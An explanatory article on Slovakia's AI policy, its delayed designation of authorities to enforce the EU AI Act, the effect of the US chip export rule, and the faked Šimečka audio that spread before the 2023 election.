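# AI policy, AI research and the 2023 election deepfake in Slovakia

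## National AI policy since 2019 and the US chip export rule

Slovakia is a member state of the European Union with about 5.4 million people and an economy that depends heavily on manufacturing. Its governments have published plans for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and it has a small research community, which includes the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava. The country drew attention abroad in 2023, when a faked audio recording of a party leader spread two days before a parliamentary election. It has been late to name the authorities that will enforce the EU's AI law.

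Most of Slovakia's AI policy comes from the Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI), which replaced the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister for Investments and Informatization in 2020. Much of its current work follows from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to their risk and applies directly in every member state. The Act bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and leaves each state to name the bodies that check compliance.

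### The plans of 2019 and 2023

Slovakia made its first commitments on AI in a general digital programme, the 2030 Digital Transformation Strategy, which the deputy prime minister's office coordinated from 2019. The strategy treated AI as one of several technologies, alongside 5G networks, blockchain and supercomputing. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note that draws on a survey and interviews from 2024, describes short-term measures for 2019 to 2022 and longer-term measures after that. The Action Plan for Digital Transformation 2019–2022 covered the short-term measures.

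Two bodies from those years are still active. AIslovakIA, a non-profit platform that began in 2019 as Slovak.AI, brings together universities, companies and the state, with support from the state budget. The Standing Commission on Ethics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (CERAI), an expert panel that MIRRI set up in 2020, advises on the legal, social and ethical aspects of AI. State spending on AI in this period is hard to reconstruct because the OECD's table of initiatives has no funding figure for the 2019 strategy.

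The next plan, for 2023 to 2026, had a separate chapter on AI, alongside chapters on the wider economy, digital infrastructure and digital society. It also set targets, indicators and budgets for its measures and provided for yearly monitoring. The plan remained in place after the change of government in 2023. Progress on it is an agenda item in MIRRI's *Zaznam XXVII. zasadnutie RV SR* (2024), the minutes of a government council on digitalisation. One modest measure that MIRRI carried out, with AIslovakIA, was to build a website that gathers AI legislation, official documents, events and study programmes, according to the entry *MIRRI Information hub for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) in the OECD's policy database.

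The OECD, which was assessing commitments on paper, judged these plans "detailed, comprehensive" and well tied to international frameworks. It also noted that Slovakia still had no dedicated AI strategy and was merging its various documents into one. A year later, the government's envoy visited the ministries and found a much less orderly situation.

### The Vision for AI

The envoy, Radoslav Štefánek, has been the government's plenipotentiary for AI since 2025. From September to November 2025 he carried out what MIRRI calls an audit of the state's readiness. He held more than 20 meetings with the heads of ministries and regulators, followed by three expert round tables on protecting children online, data centres, and language models for the public sector. The result was MIRRI's *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* ("Vision of AI for Slovakia"), dated 18 December 2025.

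Its diagnosis is blunt for a government document. MIRRI and Štefánek describe "islands of excellence in a sea of systemic fragmentation". Each ministry buys AI tools on its own, which they say costs the state millions of euros in lost bulk discounts. State registers are full of unstructured and "dirty" data that must be cleaned before it can be used for machine learning. The state also lacks secure computing infrastructure for developing and running public services that use AI. Officials alternate between fearing that they will break data protection law and using public chatbots without supervision. These findings rest on interviews, and the document has no inventory of systems or contracts that a reader could use to check the claim about lost savings. Still, ministries rarely admit that their own registers are unusable, so that part of the finding deserves some weight.

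The proposed remedy is central coordination by MIRRI, with common technical standards and joint purchasing of licences. The paper rejects building a Slovak foundation model from scratch. It proposes that the state fine-tune (further train) powerful open models on infrastructure it controls, using a national body of cleaned Slovak texts such as statutes and official decisions. This is much cheaper for a country of Slovakia's size, but its success depends entirely on the data cleaning.

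MIRRI arranged its proposals under six pillars:

- infrastructure and "AI factories", meaning large data centres for AI
- efficient public administration and control over state data
- economic growth, chiefly in manufacturing
- society, ethics and the protection of children
- education and innovation
- international partnerships

The infrastructure pillar is based on the argument that Slovakia, which gets much of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, should use that power for computing at home rather than export it. It suggests offering investors former industrial sites that already have strong grid connections. Under the ethics pillar, CERAI might gain the right to give opinions on national projects in which AI plays a key part, though the timetable commits MIRRI only to examining this.

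That timetable has three stages. By the end of June 2026, the government was to turn the Vision into a binding national strategy, set up a central team of AI specialists to help other ministries, and stop uncoordinated purchases. By the end of 2026, it was to have pilot projects running, a first version of the Slovak text corpus, and a law implementing the AI Act in force. By the end of 2027, it was to extend the successful pilots to the whole administration and open a pilot data centre. MIRRI made each stage conditional on the milestones of the previous one, which is a sensible safeguard but means that an early delay would also delay the later stages.

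Funding is the least developed part of the Vision. It lists EU programmes, structural funds, partnerships with private investors, venture capital and loans from the European Investment Bank, but gives no amounts. The Vision also relies on innovation centres, including the European Digital Innovation Hubs (EU-backed advice centres for companies), to pass state computing time and models on to small firms. This arrangement already looks fragile, because the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026), part of staff working document SWD(2026) 155, warned that funding for Slovakia's five hubs beyond May 2026 was not guaranteed, partly because national co-funding was missing.

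### Targets for offices and firms

The best-known targets in Slovak AI policy come from a separate document, the national concept for public-sector IT (NKIVS in Slovak). MIRRI's *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* (2026), a set of slides from a February workshop, summarises them. The state plans to automate 40% of its "deterministic" processes, those in which fixed rules determine the outcome, by 2030. It also plans to introduce 12 AI assistants to guide people through common life situations and to use AI in 20 important decision processes, such as estimating the effects of new legislation.

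Under the concept, AI may only advise in critical decisions, and a human must take any final decision with legal effect. Every system that affects citizens needs an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights, and offices must enter their systems in a central register before using them. The slides do not give the number of processes the 40% target covers, and without it nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether the state has met the target.

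The Commission found that the share of Slovak enterprises using AI rose from 10.8% in 2024 to 18.0% in 2025, while the EU average rose from 13.5% to just under 20%. Slovakia is on its planned path for now, though its 2030 target is 75%. About 44% of large companies use AI, compared with about 17% of small ones. None of this growth can be credited to the Vision, which appeared only in the last two weeks of 2025. The Commission described the government's measures as early and preparatory.

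### An unfinished strategy and a new council

The Vision was meant as a first step. Before its release, ITAPA, a Slovak conference on digital government, explained that the Vision would set out the country's goals and a later strategy would set out how to reach them. It added that the strategy would need a long review between ministries before it could pass.

The government missed its deadline for the second document. On 18 June 2026, twelve days before the first stage was to end, Štefánek and Emil Fitoš, the president of the IT Association of Slovakia, presented a draft that was still being edited. In their slides, *Národná stratégia pre umelú inteligenciu (NAIS)* (Štefánek and Fitoš, 2026), they reported that preparatory work had begun on 24 April, that 52 people had sent in 73 contributions, and that 13 co-authors had written the first version. AIslovakIA was to hand over the text on 22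 June. The ministries, the new government council and the cabinet would then review it, and the two men expected approval in August. Whether the cabinet adopted the strategy is unconfirmed.

The draft has ten programmes, from AI in healthcare to computing infrastructure, and is built around alternative scenarios, so that the state can fall back on simpler projects if the ambitious ones fail. Štefánek and Fitoš acknowledged that nothing obliges Slovakia to have such a strategy, and added that having one counts in international AI rankings. One of their principles is that developers of low- and medium-risk AI should avoid any dealings with the regulator.

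The government planned to consider the strategy together with the law implementing the AI Act. There was movement on that law in August. On the 26th, Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026) reported that the government wanted MIRRI to coordinate AI oversight from 1 January 2027, one day after the deadline in the Vision.

The council that was to review the strategy dates from 8 April 2026. TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026), a report by the national news agency, describes it as an advisory and coordinating body with a wider brief than the digitalisation council it replaced, since it will also shape digital policy priorities and check that digital bills are consistent with one another. Under the council's statute, the Slovak government's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026), the minister who heads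 MIRRI chairs the council and appoints and dismisses its members. It has about 40 voting seats, most of them for ministries and other state bodies. Universities share one seat, the Slovak Academy of Sciences has one, and civil society organisations have three. The president of the IT Association is one of three deputy chairs, so Fitoš helped to present a draft that his own council was then due to assess.

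The council has to meet only twice a year, and its resolutions are recommendations to the cabinet. When the chair calls a written vote, a member who doesn't reply counts as agreeing. The plenipotentiary, the only person in government who works solely on AI, sits on the council without a vote. The five tasks that the statute lists for the council concern public-sector IT, the single digital market and the coordination of digital policy in general, and none of them mentions AI.

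A dispute broke out in November 2026 over MIRRI's decision not to invite Slovensko.Digital, a watchdog group and long-standing critic of state IT projects, to join the council. According to Teraz.sk's *Rezort investícií nepozval Slovensko.Digital do novej rady pre AI* (2026), the ministry said the council should deal with AI and the digital agenda rather than with e-government. But the first task listed in the statute is to coordinate the digitalisation of public administration, including electronic services. The 2024 minutes show that Slovensko.Digital also had a seat on the earlier council. The ministry was free to choose other civil society groups, but the reason it gave does not fit its own rules.

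### Computing capacity

Slovakia needs specialised chips to fine-tune models or attract data centres. Its public computing capacity is recent and small. The Slovak Academy of Sciences installed a high-performance computer called Devana in 2023, mainly for researchers. A larger machine, Perun, is split between two sites. The part at the Technical University in Košice started running in late 2025, and the part at the Academy in March 2026. The OECD put the budget of the Academy's supercomputer project at €79.5 million, of which €70 million came from the EU's recovery fund. The Academy estimates that running the supercomputer will cost about €1.7 million a year. The Commission urged the government to secure that money for the long term and to get companies to use the machines.

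Slovakia also has EU funding for an "AI Factory Antenna", a national partner site linked to the AI Factory in Austria. A private project may soon outgrow the public ones. Speakers on a panel with Štefánek, which ITAPA summarised in *Slovakia Has an AI strategy. What Now?*, estimated that the Slovak market needs roughly 10 megawatts of computing power and described a private data centre of that size under construction. (The panel's title is no evidence that the cabinet had adopted a strategy.)

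### The AI Diffusion Rule

American companies design nearly all chips suited to such centres, which gives the US government a say over who may buy them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing for advanced AI chips to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers.

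Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, whose buyers could import chips almost freely. The partners included ten EU states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and the rule blocked almost all chip exports to them. Slovakia was in Tier 2, along with the other 16 EU members, including Austria, Czechia and Poland, and most of the rest of the world.

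Tier 2 countries faced a national cap on chip imports for 2025 to 2027, with two main exceptions. A buyer could order a limited quantity each year without using up any of the cap. A data centre operator could apply for authorised status, which required strict physical and cyber security and reporting to the US government, and then import under separate, much higher limits. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could have its national cap doubled.

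The rule expressed the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance". To get a chip's score, one multiplies the trillions of operations it performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The cap therefore came to

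790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips.

The same sum for the small-order exception, 26.9 million units per buyer per year, gives about 1,700 chips.

Slovakia was far below the cap of 49,900 H100s. If the Academy had spent its entire €79.5 million on these chips at a rough price of €25,000 each, it would have bought about 3,200, or 6% of the cap. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the private data centre's 10 megawatts could power at most about 7,800 chips, and fewer after accounting for cooling. Six centres of that size would have fitted under the cap. But a single one, if filled within a year, would have far exceeded the small-order exception, and its owner would have needed a US licence or authorised status, neither of which a competitor in Germany would have needed.

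The cap would have constrained the Vision's larger ambitions. MIRRI wants to explore joint work on an AI "gigafactory" with Austria, Czechia and Poland, which were all in Tier 2, as was Slovakia. The European Commission sizes a gigafactory at around 100,000 advanced chips, twice the basic national cap.

American officials defended the rule on security grounds. Advanced chips had reached China through third countries despite earlier controls, and officials feared that powerful AI would help hostile states with weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. They also wanted the largest training centres to stay in the United States and close allies, and saw the caps as a way to get other countries to accept American security standards in return for more chips. The worry about smuggling was well founded, but it does not clearly justify treating Slovakia differently from Germany, since both apply the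 same EU regulation on exports of sensitive goods. The best argument for the distinction is that national customs services enforce that regulation, and some do it better than others.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, who is Slovak, said they were concerned that the measure restricted access to chips for some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that Americans would gain from selling it chips without limits. Their concern reflected a problem for the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely between member states. Under the rule, a chip that a German firm could import without difficulty would have remained subject to US controls if the firm sent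 it on to Slovakia.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a replacement but did not say how it would treat the former Tier 2 countries.

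The announcement left chip exports under the controls that the department had introduced in October 2022 and widened a year later. Those controls target China and other listed destinations, which do not include Slovakia. A Slovak university or company could therefore buy H100s without a US licence or a national quota, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

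## Who enforces the EU AI Act in Slovakia

The AI Act applies to companies and public offices in Slovakia without a vote of the Slovak parliament, but an authority needs a basis in national law to inspect them. Under Article 2 of the constitution, state bodies may act only within the limits of a law and in the way it prescribes, and the AI Act leaves much of that detail to the member states. A national law therefore has to name the inspectors, set their procedure and specify how they impose fines. The legal scholars Matej Horvat and Zuzana Hamuľáková, in their chapter of Jakab and Janičková's *Umelá inteligencia v správnom práve* (2026), cite a count of 88 obligations that the Act places on member states.

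The Act provides for three kinds of national authority:

- A market surveillance authority checks AI systems in use or on sale, orders corrections and imposes fines.
- A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems.
- A fundamental rights authority, named under Article 77, may demand documents about high-risk systems. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were violated, it can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested.

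Each EU member state needs at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, and a market surveillance authority also serves as the country's single contact point. The Act requires these bodies to have permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, which is demanding for a small administration. The state must review each year whether the authorities have enough of these staff.

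### The first draft

On 2 November 2024, the day of the earliest deadline, Slovakia notified the European Commission of two fundamental rights authorities, the ombudsman and the Office for Personal Data Protection. It missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for the other authorities. The first draft of the law, LP/2025/401, went to other ministries for comment only on 1 August. Kristina Maschkanova of the law firm Čechová & Partners noted in the *AI Legislative Guide* that the law was meant to take effect on 1 January 2026, which was five months after the deadline.

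The draft made MIRRI the general market surveillance authority, responsible for every AI system that no other law assigned to a specialised body. The specialised bodies included the data protection office and the National Security Authority, which deals with cybersecurity. MIRRI would also be the contact point, coordinate AI policy, take part in AI research and encourage the safe use of AI.

Horvat and Hamuľáková describe how enforcement would have worked. MIRRI would have handled complaints and carried out inspections, including on site. If it had good reason to think that a system endangered people's health, safety or rights, it would have assessed the system against the Act. If it found a breach, it would have ordered the operator to correct the system or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. Before deciding on a fine, it could also have issued an interim measure to avert a risk.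 Delivering that measure would have opened the fine proceedings, and an appeal would not have suspended the measure. MIRRI would have had five years from the breach to impose a fine, and the operator would have had 30 days to pay once the decision was final.

The AI Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small firms.

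The draft's explanatory report excluded the Act's list of banned practices from its scope, although those bans had applied since February 2025. It also excluded the protection of fundamental rights, on the ground that the two notified bodies already had the powers they needed, but the ombudsman disagreed.

### The Office for Digital Integrity

A second draft, LP/2026/17, followed in early 2026. It also covered EU rules on data and gave market surveillance to a new regulator, the Office for Digital Integrity (Úrad digitálnej integrity). At its workshop on 27 February, MIRRI still said that the office would implement the Act through supervision, guidance and coordination. A separate regulator would have made the oversight of AI more independent of the ministry, which has AI projects of its own.

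The plan had changed by the end of the summer. In June, Štefánek and Fitoš referred to a bill on "state administration" in the field of AI and European data regulation, with a title similar to the 2025 draft's. On 13 August, according to Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026), the bill was on its way to the government's Legislative Council, which reviews bills before the cabinet votes. It covered the AI Act and the EU's Data Act and Data Governance Act, which regulate data access and sharing. On 26 August the government backed a version in which MIRRI coordinates oversight.

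The planned office had lost at least its leading role within six months of the workshop. Whether it will keep a smaller role is unconfirmed, as is the government's reason for the change. Cost is a plausible motive, since a new regulator needs its own management and support staff. The timetable may have mattered as much, because the government was a year late by August and an existing ministry can start work sooner than a new office.

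The bill's list of specialised supervisors, its rules on fines and its provisions for a regulatory sandbox are also unconfirmed. A sandbox is a controlled setting where developers test a system under a regulator's guidance before selling it. The 2025 draft set conditions for one, and the draft national strategy has a chapter on sandboxes and compliance with the Act.

It is also unconfirmed how far the bill had got in parliament by early December 2026. A government bill normally goes through three readings, then needs the president's signature and publication in the Collection of Laws. For MIRRI to take over on 1 January 2027, the bill has to complete all these steps before the end of 2026.

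### Other late countries

Horvat and Hamuľáková list Slovakia among 19 member states that had taken no official legislative steps to name their authorities by April 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of the national plans, found that most states were still behind schedule a week before the August deadline. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had established a single contact point, according to FoxxeLabs' *Ireland Sets August 2026 Deadline for National AI Office* (2026). That figure comes from a secondary source and covers only one of the duties, but it fits the pattern of delay.

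In neighbouring Poland, the lower house of parliament passed an AI law on 11 June 2026, as Rzeczpospolita reported in *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). The law creates a separate commission to supervise the market and gives citizens a right to complain. Czechia, another neighbour, is further behind, and its cabinet was only due to discuss a bill in November 2026, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The Czech bill gives oversight to the existing telecommunications regulator, and the industry ministry expects this to require at least 24 new posts and 207 million crowns (more than €8 million) by 2028. The estimate suggests that using an existing body saves less than one might expect, because most of the cost is hiring people who understand AI.

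### The ombudsman's objections

The ombudsman (*verejný ochranca práv*, "public defender of rights") objected to both drafts. He had learned of his new role only after being given it. In his comments on the 2025 draft, *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o organizácii štátnej správy*, he wrote that nobody had discussed the notification with him beforehand. MIRRI later told him that it had acted under time pressure and that the list of authorities could still change. But the draft would have written the existing list into law, so any later change would have needed an amendment.

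His main objection concerns the limits of his office. By law he protects people against public authorities, and he has no power over private companies, courts, prosecutors or police investigators. Many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk are in those areas, such as banking, insurance, criminal investigation and the courts. The Act lets a fundamental rights authority demand documents only within its own jurisdiction, so the notification gave him a new tool only for cases he could already take up. The explanatory report's claim that the notified bodies already had the necessary powers was therefore true for only some of the uses the Act covers.

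He suggested adding the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights and the commissioners for children and for people with disabilities, with a clear division of work between them. He also asked for a fixed procedure for working with the market surveillance authority. The 2025 draft had only one provision about him, which required every serious incident affecting fundamental rights to be reported to him, even if it fell outside his powers. He objected that this would create paperwork and that the provision didn't specify what he should do with the reports.

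The second draft did not solve the problem. In *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii* (February 2026), the public defender of rights wrote that the text left out his powers entirely. In 2025 he could still name the incident reports as an exception, so the drafters seem to have deleted that one provision instead of adding a procedure for it.

The ombudsman also complained about money. The 2025 budget estimate covered new posts, training and technical support for MIRRI, and he asked both times for his own office to be included in the budget tables. He expected to need lawyers who specialise in AI, outside experts, secure storage for confidential documents and better software, and warned that without them his supervision would be only a formality. In October 2024, two weeks before the notification, the Ministry of Justice had said that the new duties would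 probably bring more administrative work. A cost figure would have strengthened the ombudsman's case, but he argued that he could not give one until the law defined the extent of his jurisdiction.

It is unconfirmed whether the August bill met any of these demands. The ombudsman had asked of the first draft what would happen if the ministry supervising AI violated people's rights itself, and the bill raises the same question by choosing MIRRI. He can investigate a ministry, but neither draft set out how he would review its supervision of AI or what remedy would follow.

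### A ministry as regulator

The AI Act requires national authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". MIRRI is a ministry led by a politician and has a stake in the success of AI in the public sector. Its targets for automation and AI assistants depend on other offices adopting AI quickly. In its slides, MIRRI aims to make Slovakia the Central European leader in AI adoption in public administration, with the state creating demand for AI products as a new kind of industrial policy. MIRRI also wants to buy licences for the whole administration, and the ethics board overseeing the state's use of AI would sit within the ministry. An inspector at the ministry who found a fault in a state system could be criticising a product that MIRRI had chosen and a target that it had promised to meet.

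The ministry has a reasonable case too. The Act allows a state to designate any kind of public body and does not require the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection offices. Other governments have read it the same way. Horvat and Hamuľáková list Italy, which chose its cybersecurity agency and its digital agency, both government bodies, and Hungary, which planned to give both main roles to one government body. By contrast, six of Luxembourg's eight supervisors are independent bodies.

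Štefánek and Fitoš called strategy and regulation "two sides of one coin". MIRRI's case for central coordination also applies to enforcement, since a small country may struggle to staff one team of AI specialists, let alone a second for a regulator.

This argument is strong for private systems. MIRRI has no obvious interest in protecting a recruitment company or a maker of medical software, and specialists who have built AI services will probably inspect such products better than lawyers who have not. The argument is much weaker for state-run systems, especially those that MIRRI buys, recommends or funds. The government could easily remove most of the conflict by sending those cases to another inspector, such as the data protection office. EU law does not require this, and a separate Office for Digital Integrity would have made it largely unnecessary.

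### Two systems after the Digital Omnibus

The EU has meanwhile given Slovakia more time by amending the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Pozícia Európskeho parlamentu prijatá v prvom čítaní 16. júna 2026*, 2026). Final adoption followed on 8 July, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

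The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026, now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machines, they begin on 2 August 2028. Member states have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, as the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, explained (Ancsy, 2026). The dates for other parts of the Act did not change, and most of its transparency duties, including those on labelling deepfakes, have applied since August 2026.

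The amendment also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the government's timetable, MIRRI can't enforce them for the first month, but the criminal law on child abuse images still applies.

In two hypothetical cases, a state labour office uses AI to rank benefit claims by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, and a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. The Act lists both uses as high-risk. A program that only sorted claims by date of arrival would normally be exempt from this category, but the exemption doesn't cover programs that profile claimants. Both the office and the bank will have to assess how their system affects people's rights before they first use it.

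If the August bill keeps the division of work in the 2025 draft, MIRRI will supervise the labour office. The AI Act assigns the bank to the National Bank of Slovakia, which already supervises it, unless the state chooses another authority. The borrower's supervisor would then have no role in promoting AI, while the benefit claimant would depend on a ministry that may have set the technical standards for the disputed system.

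For fundamental rights, the positions are reversed. The ombudsman can demand documents from the labour office because it is a public authority, and the data protection office can do so if the case concerns personal data. The ombudsman has no powers over the bank, so only the data protection office could demand the bank's documents, again only in a case concerning personal data. If the bank's system treated older applicants unfairly without breaking any data protection rule, the natural body to investigate would be the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights, which handles discrimination. However, it was not one of the two bodies that Slovakia notified in 2024.

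The penalties also differ between banks and public bodies. The maximum fine for a bank with a worldwide turnover of €800 million is €24 million, because the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Act lets each state decide whether, and how much, to fine its own public bodies.

The high-risk duties apply to both systems from 2 December 2027 if they are new. Under the transitional rule in the Act's 2024 wording, a bank's existing system comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly, while public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring theirs into line. Until the duties apply, the claimant and the borrower have to rely mainly on data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person.

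### Calls for strict and light regulation

Prime Minister Robert Fico said on 13 November 2026 that AI "must be strictly regulated" and that the subject was moving to the very top of the EU's agenda (Teraz.sk, *Fico*, 2026). By then, his government was more than 15 months late in naming the authorities that would enforce the EU AI Act.

The draft national strategy has a different tone. A slide from Štefánek and Fitoš advises keeping low- and medium-risk AI away from the regulator, with the motto that where there are too many rules there are few results. They also listed the future tightening or loosening of EU rules among the uncertainties the strategy must allow for. Their position could fit with Fico's if the state were strict with high-risk systems and left the rest alone, which is roughly how the AI Act works. The state would still need a regulator with enough staff to inspect the high-risk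 systems.

The chairman of ZMOS, the association of Slovak towns and municipalities, argued in September 2026 that a single separate law could not deal with AI, according to Teraz.sk's *ZMOS* (2026). The association raised questions of responsibility, protection and human control. The 2025 draft supports his point, since it dealt almost entirely with which state body inspects and fines whom. A mayor whose office relied on a faulty AI recommendation would have to look to other laws, such as those on administrative procedure and damages, to find out who is responsible for the mistake.

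## The faked audio of Michal Šimečka before the 2023 election

A faked recording of Michal Šimečka, a Slovak party leader, spread two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The recording was a deepfake, meaning audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

Slovakia voted early because its coalition government had collapsed in December 2022. Robert Fico, the leader of the left-wing populist party Smer, had been prime minister for ten years in all and resigned in 2018 during mass protests over the murder of the journalist Ján Kuciak. He promised to end military aid to Ukraine. His main rival was Michal Šimečka, a vice-president of the European Parliament, whose liberal party Progressive Slovakia (PS) supported Ukraine and had no seats in the outgoing parliament.

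### The recording

The clip, which lasts two minutes and 13 seconds, shows still photographs of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the daily Denník N who had written for years about corruption around Fico. The sound is poor, and the clip has subtitles. A case study by the International Press Institute (IPI) and the German newspaper taz includes a translated transcript. In it, the fake Šimečka expects votes from "the settlements", meaning poor Roma communities, and mentions a local Roma leader whose people already have practice. The fake Tódová asks whether she will "win" a raffle, apparently as cover for a bribe. He replies that the amount will depend on seats in parliament and that she risks probation at most.

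Another fake clip had circulated two days earlier, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In it, a cloned voice of Šimečka announced a plan to raise beer prices by 70 to 100%.

### From Telegram to Facebook

In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced the clip's route for the Ján Kuciak Investigative Center. The file's metadata on Telegram, a messaging app with little moderation, show that it was created shortly after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel. It got about 13,000 views there and almost 500 shares.

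The clip reached a much larger audience on Facebook after Peter Marček, a former member of parliament who also holds pro-Kremlin views, posted it on two personal accounts at about 3 p.m. The posts got roughly 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. By 4 p.m. the clip was also on TikTok and being shared on mailing lists, sometimes with a written transcript.

Robert Barca, who checks Slovak Facebook posts for the news agency AFP, counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 for one Instagram post. In *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*, Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas report that Daniel Milo, then head of the Interior Ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, told CNN that hundreds of thousands of people saw posts containing the audio. Barca's figures are better evidence for the minimum reach, because Milo did not explain how he arrived at his.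 But Barca counted views, and one person can account for several.

Neither figure includes private sharing. Kőváry Sólymos searched Facebook with CrowdTangle, which covered public pages, public groups and verified profiles, and found only about 20 posts that referred to the clip. Most of the sharing happened on personal profiles, which CrowdTangle did not cover.

### Identifying the fake

Šimečka and Denník N immediately denied that the conversation had taken place. Barca began checking the clip at 3:45 p.m. He knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-generated audio, so he consulted specialists and listed passages with unnatural intonation and melody. In its published verdict, quoted in ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023), AFP said the voices "are not natural" but cautioned that no tool could give certainty.

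Two state bodies, Milo's centre and the Council for Media Services (the media regulator), separately reached the same conclusion. The centre pointed to the speakers' unnatural tempo. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the Czech journalist Ondřej Kundra noted that the fake Tódová leaves sentences unfinished and pauses oddly before replying.

These judgments rest on careful listening, not on a technical test that others could repeat. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst whom Kőváry Sólymos consulted, could not tell whether the maker had dubbed an existing recording with AI or generated the audio from a model trained on the voices. The finding that the conversation is fake is still secure, because several groups of specialists agreed on it, both supposed speakers denied the conversation, and the people who spread the clip offered no evidence that it was real.

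### Electoral silence and Meta's rule

The clip appeared during electoral silence, the 48 hours before a Slovak vote when the law restricted campaigning and much election coverage. Kundra reported that officials could say only that the recording concerned a party chairman. At 4:41 p.m., the police issued a general warning about manipulative videos and recordings.

Šimečka and the media were able to answer the clip, although some accounts give the impression that nobody could. Denník N called it a hoax at 3:58 p.m., less than an hour after Marček's first post. Šimečka dismissed it on the social network X as nonsense. AFP published its full analysis at 9:51 p.m., and Denník N followed an hour later with a longer article that included a statement from the Interior Ministry. The silence mainly limited how specific officials could be and how widely the media could carry the denial. WIRED's *Slovakia’s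 Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) drew attention abroad to this timing problem.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a policy on manipulated media that prohibited only videos edited to show someone saying words they never said, according to the WIRED passage reproduced in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (Schneier, 2023). The Slovak clip was a video file, but its pictures were ordinary photographs and only the sound was fake. Meta therefore had no clear ground under the policy for removing it and relied on fact-checking instead. When AFP rates a post as false, Meta labels it and shows it to fewer people. AFP finished its check almost ten hours after Harabin's post.

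The platforms responded unevenly to requests from the Council for Media Services. TikTok acted first, Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening, and Telegram left the clip up. Milo told CNN that TikTok and YouTube deleted copies, while Facebook deleted some, labelled others and left the rest unchanged. Marček's post was still online, with a label, when Kőváry Sólymos published her investigation in November.

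### Who made it

Harabin had forwarded the clip from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been publicly traced any further. Kőváry Sólymos found that he had forwarded material from this account 27 times before, including photographs of his meetings with supporters at a festival that September, which suggests that the account's owner had spent the day with him. He told her that he did not remember sharing the clip and hung up when she asked who owned the account. In March 2024 his spokesman told taz that sharing the clip had been a "private decision". There is therefore good evidence linking Harabin to the account, but its owner may have received the file from someone else.

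The theory of a Russian operation depends on timing and content. On 28 September Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, accused the United States of using blackmail and bribery to secure a PS victory. The state news agency RIA Novosti carried the accusation at 10:43 a.m. Slovak time, about 40 minutes after the video file was created and more than an hour before Harabin posted it. The next evening Harabin told Russian state television that there were many signs of a rigged election.

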